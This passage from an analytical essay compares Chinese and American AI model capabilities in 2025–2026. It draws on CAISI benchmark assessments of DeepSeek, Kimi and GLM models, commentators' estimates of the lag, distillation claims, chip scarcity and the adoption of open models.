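| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
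| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

"Far behind" is accurate for cybersecurity, where "over 20% more" understates the gap. The best US model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1 on both cybersecurity tests, and 22% more on SWE-bench Verified. On MMLU-Pro the difference was about one percentage point. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on science and on both mathematics tests, and it beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six of the eight tests. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were well ahead of DeepSeek on agent work, but that doesn't mean American AI in general was.

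CAISI found that one US model did about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 across 13 benchmarks for 35% less on average, although DeepSeek is famous for being cheap. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5 mini. Epoch AI rates GPT-5 mini well above V3.1 (144.2 to 138.5), so CAISI doesn't seem to have overstated its performance. But CAISI's broader heading, that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", is based on GPT-5 mini alone.

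The study followed from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the study would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices. The study's political uses are a reason to ignore Lutnick's adjectives, but the scores are harder to dismiss because METR and Epoch AI had also found DeepSeek weakest on agent tasks and software.

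### Did the 2025 estimates hold up?

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That seems to understate the gain slightly, since Kimi K2 Thinking scored 14 percentage points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench, and Epoch AI rated it more than six points higher. On agent tasks in cybersecurity and software, however, it still trailed GPT-5, which was three months old, and Opus 4, which was more than five months old.

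DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, was a better test. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results made it look about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's method resembles the ECI but works with individual tasks. A model with capability $\theta_i$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta_j$ with probability

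$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI fitted this to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas.

The six-month disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. V4 scored close to the best US model, GPT-5.5, on public tests of mathematics (97% against 100% on OTIS-AIME) and bug fixing (74% against 81%). It was further behind on non-public tests, scoring 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, and 46% against 79% on the non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

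The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and that the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one. The suspicion is reasonable, but CAISI took some precautions against bias. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running V4 properly. Epoch AI, which has no obvious stake, also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

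But that can't be the whole explanation. V4 also did badly on a cybersecurity test that CAISI built from publicly available challenges, scoring an estimated 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. DeepSeek's report didn't include that test either. So V4 may have been weaker at some kinds of work, whether or not DeepSeek had tuned it for familiar tests. Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI that the test is fair.

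The July 2026 assessments showed a similar pattern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Chinese model, which was released in June, level with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. That put it about six months behind overall, though only about four months behind in cybersecurity. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, far below Opus 4.8's 61% and no better than V4.

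Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculated a lag of about a month and a half, but on the ECI it was about five months. Agent work and short coding tasks make up 58% of the first index, which scaling01 considers more a measure of everyday usefulness than of general capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5.

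DeepSeek itself may have caught up further by then, at least in coding. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's newest V4 Flash performed close to Claude Opus 4.8 on complex coding and autonomous software tasks. Opus 4.8 was about two months old. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek's overall lag had shrunk to about two months, because V4 Pro had also looked about two months behind before CAISI ran its private tests.

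The later results broadly support the 2025 estimates. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 is close to Epoch AI's earlier average of seven months for China as a whole. The much shorter estimates come mostly from tests the developers chose themselves or from indexes that favour coding.

### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months doesn't measure how much more the leader can do than the follower. Suppose the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, $L$ months late. If $F(t)$ is the leader's capability at time $t$, the gap between them is

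$$F(t) - F(t-L)$$

which is simply what the leader has gained in the last $L$ months. If the leader speeds up, the gap grows even though the lag stays the same.

The same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If time horizons, the length of tasks that models can handle, double every $D$ months, a leader that is $L$ months ahead has a horizon $2^{L/D}$ times the follower's. With a lag of eight months and a doubling time of eight months, the leader can handle tasks twice as long. If the doubling time falls to four months, which is roughly scaling01's estimate for 2026, the same eight-month lag means the leader can handle tasks four times as long.

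DeepSeek's gap in capability seems to have widened in 2025 without a clear increase in its lag in months. When R1 came out, o1's time horizon was about one and a half times as long as R1's. When R1-0528 came out, o3's was three times as long as R1-0528's. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the gap between DeepSeek's newest model and the best US model grew from three points in January to nine in December. Some of that growth came from Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro two weeks before V3.2. Until then the gap was under six points. Epoch AI's revised scores show the pattern more clearly. On those scores, the lags for R1, R1-0528 and V3.2 are about four, six and five months, but the gaps are three, five and seven points.

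On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, which came out a day before V4, scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, which sounds like a larger gap than "eight months behind."

The estimated lag also depends on how strictly "caught up" is defined. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the frontier in early 2026, but it counted a model as having caught up unless the older frontier model was significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

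The lag also doesn't predict how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Kimi K3 was only about five months behind on the ECI, but scaling01 projects from trend lines that Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The projection uses an estimated score for Mythos Preview and assumes that both countries keep to their current pace.

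## Did commentators decide that the lead had shrunk for good, or that the alarm was overstated?

By January 2026 most prominent estimates put Chinese models several months behind American ones. Both sides could say they had been right, because the gap was smaller than many people had believed before R1 but larger than many had believed in the week Nvidia's shares crashed.

Commentators were often arguing about different claims: that a follower can match a given frontier model within months, that the lag is shrinking towards zero, or, most boldly, that a follower can take the lead. R1 was direct evidence for the first claim, because DeepSeek had just matched a frontier model. R1 alone couldn't show that the lag was shrinking or that DeepSeek could overtake anyone, because a follower that is always six months late will also match every frontier model without ever leading.

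### Who thought what

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, thought the US lead was short and shrinking. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, from late January 2025, he put it at three to six months and said Chinese companies were catching up "very, very fast". He gave the same estimate in June, which fits a steady lead better than a shrinking one. The White House later clarified that he meant only models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. CIO Dive reports that Sacks cited the close race when he warned against overregulation, while the Senate was considering a freeze on the enforcement of state AI laws.

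Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, made the clearest case that China's lag was shrinking. In March 2025 he said that China had been six to nine months behind in everything and was now probably three months behind in some areas, as Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025) reports. He thought China was already ahead in infrastructure software. Liang and Li (2025) add that he credited DeepSeek with working out how to train reasoning models and publishing the method, which would help other Chinese companies. Lee runs one of those companies, 01.AI, and a venture capital firm, so he benefits when investors believe China is competitive. By October he was more cautious about research, telling a TED conference that the US would keep a substantial lead in cutting-edge research and in business use of AI, while China would dominate consumer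 apps and robotics, according to VentureBeat.

Estimates from Google's parent company, Alphabet, also came down. Its president, Ruth Porat, said in January 2025 that the US was "probably a year-plus ahead in models", according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025). A year later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the lead at six months. Hassabis had not necessarily changed his mind, because his well-known dismissal of DeepSeek in February 2025 was about cost. He said it was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve" (Fortune, 2025). The measured lag had not halved in that time, so Porat's figure was probably too high.

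Researchers who were not selling models gave wider ranges. In March 2025 the think tank CSIS called it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two (Lim, 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.*). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment estimated in January 2026 that a Chinese company takes roughly six to 18 months to match the best new American model. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) used his estimate, along with those of Hassabis and Sacks, to rate Trump's claim "Half True".

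Very few people said outright that China would take the lead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* on 5 November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". But later that day he issued a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America", a phrase he had already used in September. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) gives his reasons as subsidized electricity in China and the threat of "50 new regulations" from American states. Neither reason concerns the quality of Chinese models. US rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Nolan (2025) notes that Huang may have a vested interest.

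"China is not behind the West," Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, said in January 2026, according to Slashdot's *China Lagging in AI Is a 'Fairy Tale,' Mistral CEO Says* (2026). Mistral competes with the American labs and releases open-weight models, so Mensch benefits if customers think such models are as good as any.

The leaders of Chinese labs were more pessimistic than Huang or Mensch. Several of them met at a Beijing conference on 10 January 2026, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates much of the discussion. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), warned that recent open-source releases might make people think China had overtaken the US, when "our gap might still be widening". He reasoned that most American models are closed, so China's success among open models shows little about how far it is behind the best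 models.

The panel's moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20%, and called that "already very optimistic". Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was the most optimistic lab researcher on the panel. He thought the probability was "quite high", but only if China could make advanced chips, build a stronger market for business software and find more people willing to take risks. He said Chinese teams can usually reproduce something within months once somebody has shown that it works, but are much less willing to work on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists.

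An analyst in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) suggested that the lab leaders were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. That is plausible, but Tang also had a reason to sound confident, because Zhipu had just listed its shares.

### What DeepSeek concluded about the gap

DeepSeek had published a similar assessment on 1 December 2025, with its V3.2 model. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Liu, Mei, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote that closed models had been improving much faster than open ones in recent months, and that the gap "appears to be widening". All the open developers they cite are Chinese and all the closed ones are American, so the comparison is in effect between the two countries.

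DeepSeek said three weaknesses held open models back: an attention mechanism that is inefficient on long texts, too little computing power spent on training after the base model is built, and poor performance as agents. It also said V3.2 knew less about the world than Google's Gemini 3 Pro because it had been trained with less computing power. By DeepSeek's account, V3.2 also needed more tokens to reach the same quality and was worse at complex tasks.

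Developers rarely admit this much, and people who thought the January alarm was overstated quoted the sentence with some satisfaction. But Liu and colleagues give no measurements showing that the gap is widening. The sentence also introduces the problem that their model, V3.2, is meant to solve, and a few paragraphs later they describe V3.2 as "significantly narrowing" the gap.

They also claim that V3.2 performs comparably to GPT-5 on reasoning, and that V3.2-Speciale, a version they trained to think for longer, is on a par with Gemini 3 Pro, then two weeks old. These are some of DeepSeek's figures, in percent except for the Codeforces ratings:

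| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 94.6 | 95.0 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 88.3 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 99.2 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 2537 | 2708 | 2386 | 2701 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 85.7 | 91.9 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 26.3 | 37.7 | 25.1 | 30.6 |
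| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 74.9 | 76.2 | 73.1 | – |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 35.2 | 54.2 | 46.4 | – |
| MCP-Mark (using outside software) | 50.9 | 43.1 | 38.0 | – |

On these figures, V3.2 was about as good as GPT-5 at reasoning, which would mean a lag of just under four months. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro is weaker. Speciale beat Gemini on all four mathematics tests in the paper and nearly tied with it on Codeforces, but it was six or seven points behind on the two tests that demand the most knowledge. It also used 77,000 tokens per Codeforces problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000. DeepSeek offered it without tool use, so it couldn't work as an agent.

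Speciale's gold-medal scores in international contests took even more computing power. For the informatics olympiad, DeepSeek generated 500 candidate solutions to each problem, filtered out the obvious failures and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning, the most the rules allow. The result is real, but it doesn't measure how well the model does when a user asks for a single answer.

One of DeepSeek's own experiments points to a larger gap on agent work. DeepSeek had a model invent tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a three-day trip under a long list of budget rules. On a sample of 50 tasks, DeepSeek's September model, V3.2-Exp, solved 12% at the first attempt, compared with 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62% for GPT-5. DeepSeek then used tasks like these to train V3.2. The model's scores on separate agent tests rose but mostly stayed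 below those of the best closed models.

Reactions to V3.2 varied by audience. Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us* described a "shockwave across the AI community". Mowshowitz (2025), in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, asked his readers for their experiences and got almost no replies. He concluded that V3.2 was strong in mathematics and good for its price, but not at the frontier.

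The scores he collected from less familiar tests suggest the mathematical ability was genuine. On one independent mathematics benchmark, Speciale tied with Gemini 3 Pro for first place, and its run cost $1.07, compared with $20.64 for GPT-5. But Speciale was very slow. One tester measured 30 to 40 tokens a second and an average of 47,000 tokens per response, or 20 minutes or more for each response.

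The DeepSeek enthusiast Teortaxes argued that V3.2 was a frontier model except at coding and agent work, where the big American labs had tuned their models heavily for customers' tasks. Mowshowitz found this plausible but replied that the point of a model is to use it. If Teortaxes is right, DeepSeek's underlying methods may have been only a few months behind, and its products further back.

Looking back on the whole year, Mowshowitz, one of the firmest critics of the alarm, thought DeepSeek had always been "behind by many months, likely about eight", and that its later releases bore this out. He didn't change his mind about January, though he called V3.2 the first noteworthy DeepSeek release since R1. He also conceded that eight months was much shorter than earlier estimates of the gap, and accepted that a Chinese company could match a frontier model in less than a year. Teortaxes, an admirer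 of DeepSeek, didn't expect it to be first to human-level AI, but thought it could "replicate anything on a shoestring budget, given some time". The two held similar views on whether DeepSeek could follow the leading labs and whether it could overtake them.

### Did DeepSeek learn from American models?

A company that reaches a given score by distillation, training on another model's outputs, may be further from leading than the score suggests, because it needs the other model to exist first. Mowshowitz made this argument about R1-0528, the May update. He thought that if the accusation of distillation was true, DeepSeek might release models comparable to American models released four to eight months earlier and still be more than 12 months behind in its ability to push the frontier.

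The evidence for the claim that DeepSeek had trained R1-0528 on the chains of thought of Google's Gemini was mostly about style. Some users noticed that the model wrote less like OpenAI's GPT-4o and more like Gemini than its predecessor had. Gemini's chains of thought had been visible, unlike OpenAI's, so DeepSeek could have trained on them. Teortaxes, who had good reason to defend DeepSeek, thought the claim was sound and that such training probably explained "some but not all" of the improvement.

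This isn't proof, because another user had the opposite impression, that R1-0528 sounded more like GPT-4o than before, and a model can pick up a style from AI-written text on the web. DeepSeek had denied the accusation by Sacks and others that it distilled the original R1 from OpenAI, but that denial doesn't settle what it did in May.

Several people replied that distillation is a sensible way to follow the leading labs. Fraser Paine, one of the commenters Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that large companies pay hundreds of millions of dollars to generate training data, and that taking it from existing models is much cheaper. Distillation also doesn't stop a company from innovating elsewhere.

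DeepSeek's work on V3.2 gives some idea of how far distillation can go. The team trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and other fields, then distilled them into one. The combined model was slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL closed the gap. A company that distils a rival's model might likewise end up just short of it, and would need its own RL to go further.

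DeepSeek clearly could do its own RL, since R1-Zero had improved enormously on AIME without any worked examples of reasoning. Speciale's mathematics scores are stronger evidence, because it beat Gemini 3 Pro, which came out too late for DeepSeek to have distilled much from it. Teortaxes called this "the realm you can't touch with distillation". That may be too strong, since DeepSeek could have distilled older models first, but distillation alone is a poor explanation for a model that outscores its likely sources. Distillation probably did make R1-0528 look closer to the frontier than DeepSeek's own research was, but it explains much less about V3.2's mathematics.

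### Would scarce chips make the lag longer?

The other argument for expecting DeepSeek to fall behind, which Amodei and Mowshowitz had made, was that as RL gets more expensive, a company short of chips should take longer to reproduce each new model.

DeepSeek used more computing power for reinforcement learning (RL) on V3.2 than on R1. Liu and colleagues report that V3.2's post-training used over 10% as much computing power as pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. (InfoQ's *DeepSeek-V3.2 Outperforms GPT-5 on Reasoning Tasks* incorrectly reports that RL used more than pre-training.) If the comparison is with V3's original 2.664 million chip-hours, 10% is about 266,000 hours, or about 1.8 times the 147,000 that DeepSeek used for R1's reasoning training. The true figure could be well above that minimum. OpenAI, by comparison, had increased its RL computing power tenfold between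 o1 and o3.

The extra training helped, and Liu and colleagues expected further gains from more of it. Gou Zhibin, a DeepSeek researcher, argued that Speciale showed RL could bring gains as large as those Google got from scaling up pre-training. That is encouraging for a company with a modest base model, but RL and pre-training both require chips. Geopolitechs was enthusiastic about V3.2 but concluded that computing power still decides who leads.

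American companies had far more computing power than Chinese ones. Lin Junyang estimated that the US had ten to a hundred times as much as China. He said that OpenAI and others devoted a huge amount of it to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. Chan told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

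The best reply is that scarcity makes engineers more efficient. Lin said that labs with plenty of chips waste many of them, and have little incentive to design their algorithms and hardware together. V3.2's new attention mechanism is a good example of what he meant. Normally a model compares each token with every earlier token, so the work grows with the square of the text's length, $L^2$. In V3.2 a small, cheap component first scores the earlier tokens, and the main model then attends only to the 2,048 that score highest:

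$$L^2 \;\rightarrow\; L \times 2{,}048$$

At the end of a 128,000-token text, the main model looks at about one sixtieth as many tokens as before. The overall saving in computation is smaller, because the scoring component still processes all of them. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality when it compared V3.2-Exp with the last version of V3.1.

Savings like these let a follower reproduce a frontier model with fewer chips. They help less with catching up completely, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American labs can apply them to many more chips. For efficiency to shrink the lag, DeepSeek would have to find savings faster than its rivals could adopt them.

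The evidence from 2025 doesn't settle the question. DeepSeek's lag on Epoch AI's index went from about four months for R1 to between five and eight for V3.2, which is consistent with the chip argument, but the error ranges are too wide to be sure. Conditions also changed in January 2026, when the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a better chip than Chinese companies could previously buy legally, subject to a 25% tariff and a cap on volume. Sheehan told Tuquero that this eroded part of the American advantage, although the trend towards models that need more computing power still favoured the US. Amodei had not softened his position. At Davos that month he compared AI chips to nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026).

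### Does wide use matter more than the top score?

Some commentators thought it mattered more whose models people used than whose were best. In October 2025 Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called open-source AI "China's game right now" (Nolan, 2025, *Open-source AI is 'China's game right now'*). Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) quotes his colleague Martin Casado, who said there was an 80% chance that an American AI start-up he met was using a Chinese open model. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya moved much of his company's work to Moonshot's Kimi K2 because it performed better for his purposes and was "a ton cheaper than OpenAI and Anthropic".

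This is the strongest case that something lasting changed in 2025, because it holds even if the lag doesn't shrink. A model that is six months behind, costs a fraction as much and runs on the customer's own machines is good enough for a lot of work. The case also doesn't depend on DeepSeek. Tang Jie described Zhipu, Qwen and Kimi as constantly overtaking one another, so if one had a bad year, customers could choose another Chinese model. If American companies build on these models, Chinese developers gain influence over the tools and standards others use. Huang made a similar argument when he said America had to win over "developers worldwide", though in his case they would be developers who use Nvidia's chips.

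The evidence for this argument is thin. Casado was giving his impression of the founders he meets, and start-ups are unusually sensitive to price. Egypt Independent cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, showing that closed models still accounted for roughly 70% of downloads. Closed models can't be downloaded, so the figures presumably measure use. If so, most use went to closed models even though developers can easily switch to cheaper ones on the service. Experts told Tuquero that the available figures on which models companies prefer are generally unreliable.

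Wide use is also a different measure from capability. A cheap model that answers most customers' questions can be the more important product and still fail at the long software and cybersecurity tasks where DeepSeek was weakest. Governments worry most about those tasks, and businesses may come to spend the most on them. If the gap there grows, a low price will attract fewer of those customers.
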